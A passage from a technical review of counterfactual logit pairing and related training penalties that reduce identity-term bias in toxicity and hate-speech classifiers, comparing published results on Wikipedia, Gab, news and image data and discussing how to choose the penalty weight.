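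where i is 1 if the term is present and 0 if it is masked, and c is 1 in a hateful context and 0 in a neutral one. The term has its own weight w, the context has the weight v, and u is the extra effect of the term in a hateful context. Masking the term changes the logit by w + u·c.

OC penalises this change in every training text. The penalty is zero for neutral texts only if w = 0, and for hateful texts only if w + u = 0, so it forces w = u = 0. SOC penalises the average change, w + u·E[c], where E[c] is the share of hateful contexts among the samples. If that share is 0.2 and u is 2, the penalty is zero at w = −0.4:

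| | Added by the term in a neutral context | Added in a hateful context |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, with w = 1 and u = 2 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| OC | 0 | 0 |
| SOC, with u = 2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |

A classifier trained with SOC can therefore still learn that a group's name makes a hostile sentence worse, which a hate speech classifier needs to learn. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this may be why SOC detected hate speech better than removing the terms did.

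This freedom also weakens the guarantee, because SOC doesn't require u to be the same for every term. If u were 2 for "Jews" and 0 for "white", the same hateful sentence would have a logit 1.6 higher with the first word than with the second, and the SOC penalty would still be zero. The result also depends on the language model. If half of its samples were hateful, the term would have to add −1 in neutral contexts and +1 in hateful ones.

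In practice, five samples do not fully free the interaction. The square of a noisy average includes the noise, so with independent samples the expected penalty is

(w + u·E[c])² + u²·Var(c)/5.

Here Var(c) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the second part is 0.128. With one sample it would be 0.64, and the penalty would be the same as OC applied to the sampled contexts. More samples constrain u less but make training slower. Even with five, an epoch took 19 minutes 38 seconds, almost four times as long as in ordinary training.

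If the classifier cannot represent the interaction, u is 0 and both penalties reduce to αw², which only shrinks the term's own weight. Suppose the labels pull w upwards with a constant force of 0.3. With α = 1, the squared penalty balances this at 2w = 0.3, so w settles at 0.15. An absolute penalty with λ = 1 would hold w at zero, and in both cases the classifier learns nothing about context.

### Letting a model choose the words

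Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR* (short for Divergence-Based Regularization), apply the same idea to words that act as shortcuts, such as "not", which often signals a contradiction between two sentences. Nobody supplies a list. The method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier.
2. For each training text, use an explanation method to find the three tokens that contributed most to the score of the correct label.
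3. Train a small network to predict the label from those three tokens alone. The more its class probabilities vary, the more the text counts as a shortcut example, on a scale from 0 to 1 within each batch.
4. Mask the tokens with a probability equal to that number. The masking therefore differs from epoch to epoch and mostly affects shortcut examples.
5. Train a new classifier with the ordinary loss plus λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its outputs for the original and the masked text.

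Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), checking claims against evidence (FEVER) and recognising duplicate questions (QQP). Each has harder test sets on which the usual shortcuts fail. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | DBR | DBR, always masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, standard | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
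| MNLI, hard | 77.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| HANS (for MNLI) | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| FEVER, standard | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| FEVER, symmetric 1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| FEVER, symmetric 2 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| QQP, standard | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| PAWS (for QQP) | 33.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

DBR improved accuracy on all the harder sets with almost no loss of accuracy on the standard ones. Its 41.8% on PAWS is still below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers. An older method that gives less weight to shortcut examples reached 57.4% on PAWS, but its accuracy on standard QQP fell to 85.2%.

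Automatic selection is riskier for toxicity classification. The three most influential words in a toxic comment are often insults, and penalising the classifier for relying on them would teach it to ignore evidence it needs. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with "excellent" in a film review. Masking only some of the time reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. A user who wants to protect particular groups could use the same random masking and divergence but still choose the words to mask from a list of sensitive terms.

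### Penalties on gradients

Some related methods estimate a word's influence from gradients instead of removing the word. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, use an explanation method called *integrated gradients*. It moves in small steps from an uninformative input to the real text and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word at each step. The words' contributions sum to the total change in the output. Liu and Avci add λ Σ (a − t)² to the loss, where a is the contribution of a listed term and t is the value the user wants, here zero.

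In the toy model, a term contributes w + u·c/2 to the logit of a text that contains it, because the method divides the interaction equally between the term and the context. This contribution can be zero in both neutral and hateful texts only if w = u = 0, so the penalty is again as strict as OC. Liu and Avci note that it makes the classifier ignore identity terms even when they are used as insults.

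Their tests used a convolutional network and about 96,000 Wikipedia comments for training. On template sentences, the AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.952, and the summed differences in false positive rates fell from 2.77 to 0.01. On ordinary comments, F1 rose from 0.728 to 0.752, whereas replacing all identity terms with one token lowered it to 0.607. Training an already finished classifier with the penalty for two more epochs reduced the differences in false positive rates to zero, with an F1 of 0.720.

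The method is slow because each training text needs many gradient calculations. Training took 30 minutes instead of one minute with 50 steps from the uninformative input to the text, and six minutes with 10 steps. Liu and Avci stop part of the gradient by treating the word embeddings along the path as constants. They say this is because differentiating through the path would break the mathematical properties of integrated gradients, and because the second derivatives for the embeddings are slow to compute. The embeddings still change during training, because the ordinary loss updates them as the rest of the network adapts to the penalty.

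A single gradient takes less computation. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, define *prediction sensitivity* as |∂f/∂a|, the rate at which the prediction changes with the protected attribute a. They propose monitoring it to raise an alarm about individual predictions. They note that its scale differs between models, that it describes only one point, and that it misses other features that carry the same information as a. In their test on census data, the feature with the highest average sensitivity was a person's family relationship, probably because categories such as "husband" reveal gender.

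The second weakness is serious for confident classifiers. In the worked example, masking the term lowers the logit by 3.89 and the score from 0.98 to 0.50. Near 0.98, a small change in the logit changes the probability by only about 0.02 times as much, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 3.89 × 0.02, or about 0.08. Integrated gradients reduce this error by also including gradients from the steeper part of the curve.

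In *Prediction Sensitivity*, Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) address the third weakness with a second model that predicts a person's group from all the features. They multiply each feature's influence on this prediction by its influence on the classifier's output and add up the products. The monitor then needs neither the label nor the group when the classifier is in use. It can raise false alarms, because the second model also learns correlations that are not causal. Maughan and colleagues argue that the monitor won't miss violations if the second model captures the correlations correctly and the gradients are smooth, but saturation like that in the example breaks the smoothness condition.

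Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, compared this kind of measure with human judgement. Crowdworkers read 900 wrong predictions from an occupation classifier and 900 from a toxicity classifier, and said whether each looked biased by gender. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the majority verdicts:

| Measure | Occupation | Toxicity |
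|---|---|---|
| Difference between gender-swapped texts | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Sensitivity to a list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Sensitivity weighted by a gender model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, multiplied by the word embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

With a fixed word list, sensitivity did barely better than swapping. Most of the improvement came from the gender model, which also gave weight to words such as "social" and "architecture" that happened to be linked with gender in the data. This is evidence that a list of explicit terms misses part of what people regard as bias. Even the best correlations were moderate, and the annotators often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.43 and 0.47).

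Krishna and colleagues use sensitivity only as a measure. If it were used as a training penalty, training could reduce it by scaling up the logits, without changing how much the classifier relies on the term. In the example, doubling every logit would raise the score from 0.98 to 0.9996 and reduce the gradient of the probability by a factor of more than twenty.

### Penalties on attention

A penalty can also apply to values inside the network. Transformers such as BERT use *attention*, a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the input affects the representation of every other part. In *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, Dong and Quan (2026) replace a person's sensitive attribute with each of its other possible values and penalise the squared change in the attention between that attribute and the remaining features. They work with tables of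 customer data, not text.

Dong and Quan first tried a penalty on the predictions. It made the predictions fair but much less accurate, which they attribute to the penalty restricting the whole network and not only the part that handles the sensitive attribute. Garg and colleagues saw no comparable loss of AUC on text, so the problem may be specific to Dong and Quan's data or network.

On bank fraud data, with age as the sensitive attribute, the attention penalty reduced the average gap between counterfactual scores from 0.080 to 0.065 in a standard transformer, which has connections that carry information past the attention step. In a new network without those connections, the penalty reduced the gap from 0.073 to zero, and the AUC fell only from 0.893 to 0.891. Equal attention therefore does not imply equal predictions in the kind of network that most text classifiers use. A developer who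 wants equal outputs from BERT has to penalise the outputs or at least test them.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The numerical value of λ means little without the distance it multiplies:

| Work | What the penalty measures | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | absolute difference in logits | 0.05, 1 and 5 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | squared change in the logit | 0.1 and 1 |
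| Li and colleagues | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1.5 and 3 |
| Liu and Avci | squared contribution to the probability | 1,000,000 |

Liu and Avci's weight is less extreme than it looks. The square of a 0.001 contribution is one millionth, which adds 1 to the loss at that weight. But the average contribution of "gay" in the ordinary classifier was 0.272, which would add about 74,000, so the penalty almost rules out contributions of that size.

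If the penalty uses absolute differences in logits, it outweighs the label on every original text in a pair when λ is 1 or more, as in the earlier example of "That's so gay". Class weights change this threshold. Kennedy and colleagues multiplied the loss on hateful Gab posts by ten, so the penalty had less relative weight on those posts than on harmless ones.

Dong and Quan set the weight to λ = 10^⌊L/R⌋, where L and R are the ordinary loss and the unweighted penalty on the first batch and the brackets mean rounding down. They report that this formula generally produced counterfactual fairness. However, the weight is very sensitive to L/R. It is 1,000 when L is three times R and 100 million when L is eight times R. Using L/R itself as the weight would make the two parts of the loss equal at the start.

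Searching for λ is safer. Liu and Avci increased λ by factors of ten and kept the value with the best F1 on development data. That data had the same imbalance as the training data, so choosing by F1 alone could favour a classifier that keeps the bias. It is better to set a limit on the gap between paired scores, choose the smallest λ that meets it, and then check how many toxic comments with sensitive terms the classifier still catches.

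### How shrinking the logits lowers the penalty

A classifier can also reduce the penalty by making its predictions less confident, without changing how it treats sensitive terms. If training halves every logit, the pair in the worked example moves from 3.89 and 0 to 1.95 and 0. The penalty halves and the scores become 0.875 and 0.5. The ranking of comments, the AUC and every classification at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same.

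Shrinking the logits raises the ordinary loss, because correct predictions become less certain, but with a large λ the drop in the penalty can outweigh this. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on every comment, and 5% of the comments have a masked copy with a logit of 0. Cutting every logit by 10% raises the average ordinary loss by 0.009 and lowers the average penalty by 0.019λ. The cut therefore lowers the total loss at λ = 1 but raises it at λ = 0.05.

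Kannan and colleagues came across this effect in a control experiment. They paired random images, usually of different things, and penalised the difference between their logits. They called this "clean logit pairing", which has the same abbreviation as counterfactual logit pairing but a different purpose. To their surprise, it seemed to protect the classifier against altered images. They suspected that the penalty worked by making the logits smaller, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly ("logit squeezing"), which worked even better on handwritten digits. Li and colleagues found that DBR lowered their classifier's confidence overall. They interpret this as less reliance on shortcuts, but a general shrinking of the logits would also lower confidence.

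Shrinking alone cannot explain Garg and colleagues' results, because the cosine similarity between the sensitive terms' embeddings also rose, and cosine similarity does not depend on vector length.

Three checks can separate the two effects:

- Divide the average logit difference between pairs by the standard deviation of the logits over ordinary comments. Scaling every logit leaves this ratio unchanged.
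- Compare flip rates at a threshold of 0.5, which scaling also leaves unchanged.
- Train a control classifier with the same λ on random pairs, as Kannan and colleagues did. If its gap falls as much, the choice of pairs contributed nothing.

In the extreme case, the model gives every input the same output. In Dong and Quan's tests on insurance data, an ordinary network predicted a claim of 202.40 for every customer, even without a fairness penalty. This made it perfectly fair by their measure but useless for setting prices.

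### Whether the failure of logit pairing on images matters here

The image method from which CLP descends performed much worse in a later test than in its first results. Kannan and colleagues trained a classifier to give similar logits to an image and a deliberately altered copy. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 3.9% for training on altered images without the pairing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, cite a later test by Engstrom and colleagues that reduced such a model's accuracy to 0.6%.

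The variants that need the least compute did worst in Mosbach and colleagues' tests. The attack in these tests follows the gradient to find a small change to the input that makes the classifier fail. On handwritten digits, clean logit pairing had 62.4% accuracy under the standard attack, but only 4.1% when the attack used more and larger steps and 10,000 random starting points. For logit squeezing, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. The penalties had made the loss so uneven that the standard attack got stuck and missed harmful changes that still existed.

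Pairing images with altered copies held up better. It raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% when added to training on a half-and-half mix of normal and altered digits, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% when added to training on altered digits alone. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly describes logit squeezing as mostly hiding the gradient but slightly improving resistance to attacks that don't use one.

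Word swaps avoid this failure because a tester can run all of them. An image has too many possible alterations to test, so a search can miss the harmful ones, but a sentence with one of 35 listed terms has only 34 single swaps. If a CLP classifier gives every version the same score, the tester has ruled out any difference among them.

The failure does matter for inputs outside the list, such as unlisted terms and paraphrases, where testers again have to search. It also matters when testers check a trained classifier with gradients. A penalty that distorts the loss can lower prediction sensitivity while the classifier's output still depends on the word, so they need to confirm a low value by swapping words.

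## What the penalty did in tests on toxicity and hate speech classifiers

In the main experiments, the penalty made classifiers' outputs depend much less on group names, while overall measures such as AUC and F1 changed little. Some penalised classifiers did worse on narrower measures, missing more toxic comments about the listed groups or spreading their errors less evenly between groups. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks much smaller than current language models.

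### Wikipedia comments

Garg and colleagues compared ordinary training of their convolutional network with blindness, counterfactual augmentation and the penalty at three weights. They trained each version in ten runs of five epochs and averaged the results. They measured AUC on Wikipedia comments but fairness on a private collection from another forum, where sensitive terms are more common. They also used template sentences such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", in which the sensitive term should never affect the score.

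The first three columns of the table give the token fairness gap for the 35 training terms. The last two give the average difference in error rates between comments that mention different terms.

| Training | Token gap, non-toxic comments | Token gap, non-toxic templates | Token gap, toxic templates | TNR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
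| Blindness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

At λ = 1, the penalty removed 95% of the token gap on non-toxic comments. Augmentation removed only 9%, and it widened the gap on non-toxic templates.

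The AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. This is limited evidence that the penalty is harmless, because sensitive terms are rare in the Wikipedia data. The word "gay", for example, appears in about 0.5% of the comments, so a classifier could get much worse at judging those comments with almost no effect on the overall AUC.

The scores for "Some people are" followed by four different terms show how the methods differ:

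| Training | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Only the penalised classifier gets all four sentences right at a threshold of 0.5. Blindness treats them equally but flags them all. Augmentation lowers the score for "gay" but still flags that sentence. The penalty makes the score for "straight" slightly worse, raising it from 0.02 to 0.14.

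The network trained with the penalty gave the sensitive terms an average score of 0.12 when each appeared alone, while the common token that replaces them under blindness scored 0.54. Both methods make the terms interchangeable, but the penalised network learned to score them as mostly harmless.

### Error rates between groups

The penalty had a mixed effect on equalised odds. At λ = 1, it more than halved the TNR gap, so the classifier treated harmless comments about different groups more evenly. But the TPR gap rose from 0.082 to 0.104, so the classifier caught toxic comments less evenly across groups. Blindness had almost the same effect.

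The TPR gap may have grown because attacks on some groups are easier to recognise without the group's name than attacks on others. In an invented example, 90% of the toxic comments mentioning Muslims also contain an ordinary insult, but only 70% of those mentioning gay people do. A classifier that treats both names as signs of toxicity could catch nearly all the toxic comments in both groups. One that ignores the names and relies on the insults would catch 90% and 70%, a gap of 0.20.

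The penalised classifiers also caught fewer of the toxic comments that mention a listed term, partly because of asymmetric pairs. Garg and colleagues measured this at a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the penalty lowers the scores of all comments with sensitive terms, a lower threshold would catch some of the missed toxic comments but cause more false alarms.

The smallest weight, λ = 0.05, had the best balance. It halved the token gap, reduced the TNR gap by almost a third and lowered the TPR gap slightly, from 0.082 to 0.078. The change in the TPR gap may be due to chance, because Garg and colleagues do not report the spread over their ten runs. Augmentation did not improve the TPR gap, which was 0.083, although they describe it as improving both error gaps.

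### Hate speech classifiers on news articles

Kennedy and colleagues tested the penalty on BERT. They trained one set of classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and tested them on another 1,586 posts, 372 of them hateful. They also ran the classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the listed group names. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, apart from quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false alarm.

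The simplest alternative tested, *word removal*, deletes the listed names from the training and test texts. The table compares it with penalties based on occlusion (OC, one context) and on sampling and occlusion (SOC, several contexts). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the true positive rate. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs.

| Training on Gab | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on news |
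|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.91 ± 3.1 | 69.87 | 66.83 | 77.79 ± 4.8 |
| Word removal | 63.44 ± 3.1 | 67.61 | 60.08 | 89.78 ± 3.8 |
| OC, α = 0.1 | 64.14 ± 3.2 | 60.56 | 69.72 | 89.43 ± 4.3 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.52 ± 1.3 | 70.17 | 69.03 | 83.16 ± 5.0 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 66.67 ± 2.5 | 64.29 | 69.41 | 90.06 ± 2.6 |

Ordinary BERT wrongly flagged 22% of the news articles, and SOC with α = 1.0 wrongly flagged 10%. With ten runs each, this difference of 12.3 points is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The higher F1 of SOC with α = 0.1 is much less certain, because the gap of 1.6 points over ordinary BERT is only about one and a half standard errors.

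OC, the plain form of the technique with masked pairs, was no better overall than deleting the sensitive terms. Both had an F1 of about 64 and a news accuracy of just under 90%, but word removal missed more hateful posts and OC flagged more harmless ones.

The average precision and recall imply roughly these numbers for the Gab test set:

| Training | Hateful posts caught, of 372 | Harmless posts flagged, of 1,214 |
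|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 249 | 107 |
| Word removal | 224 | 107 |
| OC, α = 0.1 | 259 | 169 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 257 | 109 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 258 | 143 |

OC reduced false alarms on news articles but increased them by more than half on Gab. One likely reason is that Kennedy and colleagues gave hateful posts ten times the weight in training. A classifier that is penalised heavily for missing hateful posts, and can no longer rely on group names, may start flagging posts for other words.

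The changes in word importance under SOC fit this explanation. "Blamed", "punished" and "poisoned" each rose by roughly 300 to 500 places, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection with hate speech, rose 5,606 places and entered the top 20, so some of the classifier's new evidence may be as accidental as the old.

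A second set of classifiers, trained on posts from Stormfront, had less room for improvement. Ordinary BERT correctly classified 92.29% of the 5,000 news articles used for this test, which contain ten of the group names. OC raised the figure to 95.39%, and SOC with α = 1.0 raised it to 95.40%. F1 fell from 55.44 to 53.82 with OC and to 54.97 with SOC. Both drops were smaller than the spread between runs.

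The news test measures only false alarms, so a classifier that never flags anything would score 100%. It also compares long, edited articles with short posts. Kennedy and colleagues did not report error rates for each group or scores for swapped sentences, so we cannot tell from their results whether the classifiers treated groups more equally.

### An attempt to repeat the results

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with Kennedy and colleagues' code. Their scores on Gab were lower for almost every method, including ordinary BERT:

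| Training on Gab | F1, original | F1, repeated | News accuracy, original | News accuracy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.91 | 60.14 | 77.79 | 70.48 |
| Word removal | 63.44 | 57.84 | 89.78 | 84.35 |
| OC, α = 0.1 | 64.14 | 56.45 | 89.43 | 90.23 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.52 | 64.24 | 83.16 | 74.56 |

The results are more favourable when each method is compared with ordinary BERT from the same laboratory. In the repeated test, SOC improved both F1 and news accuracy by about four points. OC improved news accuracy by almost 20 points but lowered F1 by 3.7. OC therefore still reduced false alarms on news more, while SOC still detected hate speech better.

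Purohit and colleagues' results support one of the main claims, that SOC has higher recall than word removal on Gab, although they say they could not reproduce it. Their recall was 66.21 for SOC and 55.98 for word removal, a difference of 10.2 points, compared with 9.0 in the original. They seem to have counted their lower absolute scores as a failure. They suggest that their different hardware may have lowered the scores, but differences in software or settings are more likely, because a slower processor would not normally make a classifier less accurate.

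Purohit and colleagues count the improvement on news articles as reproduced, but with Stormfront, SOC with α = 1.0 did worse than ordinary BERT, classifying 90.86% of the articles correctly compared with 91.87%. OC scored 92.56% and word removal 93.53%. All these differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

Another test used a new set of 8,189 training and test posts from Twitter. OC raised F1 from 51.58 to 69.09, mostly by raising precision from 49.36 to 84.74. This is a surprisingly large effect for a penalty on a few group names. If over-reliance on those names had caused the low precision, removing them should also have raised it, but word removal reached only 50.71. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, and it does not measure bias.

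### Google's tutorial

The most striking published figures come from TensorFlow's tutorial on counterfactual logit pairing. It takes a convolutional network already trained on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, and trains it for one more epoch with the penalty. It makes the pairs by deleting any of 50 words, such as "he", "wife" and "lesbian", from the comments. The tutorial reports that the flip rate fell from about 13% to 1.3% for comments that mention women and from about 14% to 1.4% for those that mention men. Google's announcement of the method, *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (Radharapu, 2023), gives the same figures.

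These figures probably do not measure what they were meant to measure. TensorFlow's *def flip_count()* reads the classifier's decision on the altered copy from a named column. In the first evaluation, that column is "toxicity", which holds the human raters' labels, so the initial 13% would be the share of comments on which the classifier disagreed with the raters.

The other numbers in the tutorial support this reading. The initial "flip rate" for all comments is 8%, close to the 7.3% error rate implied by the 92.7% accuracy in the training log. The final figures must measure something else, because a 90% fall in disagreement with the raters would mean an overall error rate of about 0.8%, which contradicts the log. The second evaluation names no column for the altered copies, and neither evaluation appears to run the classifier on comments with the words deleted.

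The tutorial also has no control network trained for an extra epoch without the penalty. When Klu and Sethi tested the same set-up on comments with the keywords deleted, the overall flip rate did not fall.

A second problem is that the tutorial's loss compares probabilities, despite the name "logit pairing". The tutorial's network ends in a sigmoid. According to TensorFlow's pages on the loss function and the model wrapper, the loss function, *model_remediation.counterfactual.losses.PairwiseMSELoss*, takes the model's predictions, and the wrapper calculates the penalty from them.

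This makes the penalty much weaker than Garg and colleagues' version at the same λ. For the earlier pair, a harmless comment with a score of 0.98 and a copy with 0.50, the squared difference in probability has a gradient of 2 × 0.48 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.019, with respect to the comment's logit. The ordinary loss, which corrects the wrong score, has a gradient of 0.98. With λ = 1, the penalty adds only 2% to that gradient, while a penalty on the absolute difference in logits would double it.

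The same weakness appears in the training log, where the penalty averaged 0.0005 and the ordinary loss 0.21, so the penalty made up about 0.25% of the total. To compare logits instead, a user has to remove the sigmoid from the last layer, set the cross-entropy function to expect logits, and apply the sigmoid only when reporting scores. The user then has to choose λ again, because the same value now has a much larger effect.

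### Related methods on newer networks

More recent tests on toxicity data have mostly used other remedies for the same fault. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* compares several of them on about 86,000 tweets, using BERT and its successor RoBERTa, but does not test the penalty. Masking the words only in the training data made almost no difference to performance, because the words still appeared in the test data and the classifiers had already learned their meaning during pretraining. The penalty avoids this problem by training the classifier on the original and masked text together.

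The paper's own method trains three small classifiers on top of a shared language model. One uses the whole text, another uses only the listed words, and the third combines the two. To classify a text, the system takes the combined score and subtracts the score that the listed words would produce by themselves, so a group's name can still affect the result through its context.

With RoBERTa, the method lowered the false positive rate on tweets with harmless identity terms from 8.40% to 2.85%, while overall F1 rose slightly, from 91.70 to 91.86. F1 also rose from 81.78 to 86.12 on 6,000 sentences that people had written to fool classifiers.

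The penalty had a drawback that overall F1 barely shows, similar to the one in Garg and colleagues' tests. In another comparison, which used a larger RoBERTa and a filtered training set, the false positive rate for harmless identity terms fell from 8.22% to 3.83%. F1 on tweets with those terms also fell, from 90.21 to 86.36, while overall F1 fell by only 0.11 points. Fewer false positives would normally raise F1, so the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets.

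A stronger pretrained network does not remove the need for a remedy. *UNMASK* (2026) measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity group and label in Civil Comments. RoBERTa scored 55.66% after ordinary training, 3.31 points below the older BERT, although it was better than BERT at avoiding shortcuts when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

*UNMASK* looks for shortcuts automatically and trains a classifier to rely on them less. Compared with a simpler way of finding the shortcuts, it made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identity groups but less accurate on toxic ones. This is the clearest recent example of the trade-off, although the method is not a prediction-difference penalty.

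Augmentation can have a similar effect on swapped sentences. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, training with swapped copies reduced the token fairness gap on harmless templates such as "hug [identity term]". On toxic templates such as "destroy [identity term]", it did not shrink the gap for age terms and widened it for every other category. Garg and colleagues found the reverse on their English templates, so the effect of augmentation seems to depend on the data and on how the copies are made.

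### A wider group gap in image classifiers

The clearest measured conflict between the penalty and group fairness comes from tests on photographs. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in portraits. After five annotators checked the results, 230 edited portraits remained for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 144 for LFW, another collection. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

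In the table, the flip rate is the share of predictions that change when the apparent sex is changed. The group gap is the largest difference between the sexes in true positive or false positive rate, the rates that equalised odds compares.

| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA group gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
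| Augmentation | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Penalty | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

Of the three methods, the penalty had the lowest flip rate on both collections and the widest group gap. Jung and colleagues attribute the wide gap to features that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. The editor changes the jawline or beard but not hair length, so using hair length does not increase the penalty. They prove that if a person's sex does not affect a classifier's predictions, the group gap is at most the largest change in those predictions that hair length can cause.

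To test the explanation, the researchers edited hair length in the CelebA photographs. This changed 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.37% of the penalised classifier's, so training with the penalty had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

Their remedy trains a new classifier to imitate the ordinary one while relying less on hair length. For each pair of photographs, the new classifier has to match the average of the ordinary classifier's two outputs. This reduced the CelebA group gap to 13.23 and the flip rate to 4.44, but accuracy fell to 93.08%. An older method that gives different weights to the training examples reduced the gap to 24.21 and the flip rate to 5.50, with an accuracy of 95.16%.

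The result does not apply directly to text. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the penalty widened one of the two error gaps and narrowed the other. But the result confirms that a lower flip rate does not guarantee more equal error rates. TensorFlow's guidance also warns that the penalty may affect performance on particular groups. It recommends measuring this separately and correcting it with MinDiff, a method in the same library that penalises differences between groups.

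### What the results mean for choosing λ

Garg and colleagues' results suggest searching for λ between 0.05 and 1 when the penalty is on absolute differences in logits. Raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered the token gap by only 0.005 and raised the TPR gap by another 0.008. Garg and colleagues tested no values between 0.05 and 1, so a user could try 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to see where the classifier starts to miss more toxic comments about some groups.

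The best λ depends on which errors do more harm. A larger λ may suit a website that deletes flagged comments automatically, because false alarms silence people who mention their own group, while a smaller one may suit a forum with frequent harassment. The best λ also depends on the type of text. With SOC, Kennedy and colleagues' larger weight was better for news articles, but the smaller one caused fewer false alarms on Gab. Users should therefore compare weights on text from the platform where they will run the classifier, and set the decision threshold again for each weight.

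Limiting the loss of overall accuracy does not prevent the gap between groups from widening. Among classifiers that kept at least 98% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy, Jung and colleagues chose the penalty weight with the lowest flip rate, but this selected classifiers with a wider group gap. In the Wikipedia data, a classifier could misjudge every comment containing "gay" and lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy. Limiting the loss in true positive rate and true negative rate for each group separately is better.

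Checking such a limit requires more labelled comments than most test sets contain. About 500 of the 868 Wikipedia comments containing "gay" are toxic, so a random tenth of the data would include about 50 of these toxic comments. If the classifier catches 80% of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the test could not reliably detect a loss of two or three points. Reducing the standard error to two points would require 400 toxic comments for each group.

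The user also needs several training runs for each value of λ. Kennedy and colleagues' two SOC weights had average F1 scores of 69.52 and 66.67, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and each weight is run only once, the weight with the lower average would score higher about one time in six.

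## How a classifier can still be biased after the gap closes

A classifier can still treat groups differently after the penalty brings the measured gap to zero. If masking the listed terms never changes a comment's score, the score depends only on the remaining words, but the penalty doesn't limit which of those words affect it. They can include group names missing from the list, words that usually accompany a group, and words that reveal the author's dialect or the topic.

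### Group names missing from the list

Garg and colleagues kept 12 words and three phrases out of training to see whether the penalty's effect would extend to them. It mostly did not. With λ = 5, the token fairness gap on non-toxic comments fell by 99% for the training terms but by only 16% for the held-out ones (from 0.091 to 0.076). The held-out gap was larger at λ = 1 (0.084) than at λ = 0.05 (0.078), so part of this small improvement may be due to chance. The held-out gap was 0.087 with augmentation and 0.090 with blindness. Making the embeddings of the listed words similar apparently does little to change how the network handles other group names.

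Blindness can even create a gap. The ordinary network scored "Some people are straight" at 0.02 and "Some people are Christian", which contains a held-out term, at 0.04. Under blindness, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16. With the penalty at λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14, but the average gap shows that this good result is not typical of held-out terms.

Developers can detect the problem only if they keep some terms out of training. These held-out terms should include altered spellings, because people use them to avoid filters. In Wang and Song's test, the language model Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of which used altered spellings. After testing on the held-out terms, developers can add them to the list and train the final classifier on all the terms. The earlier result then estimates how the final classifier will perform on terms that nobody thought to include.

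### A penalty that needs no list

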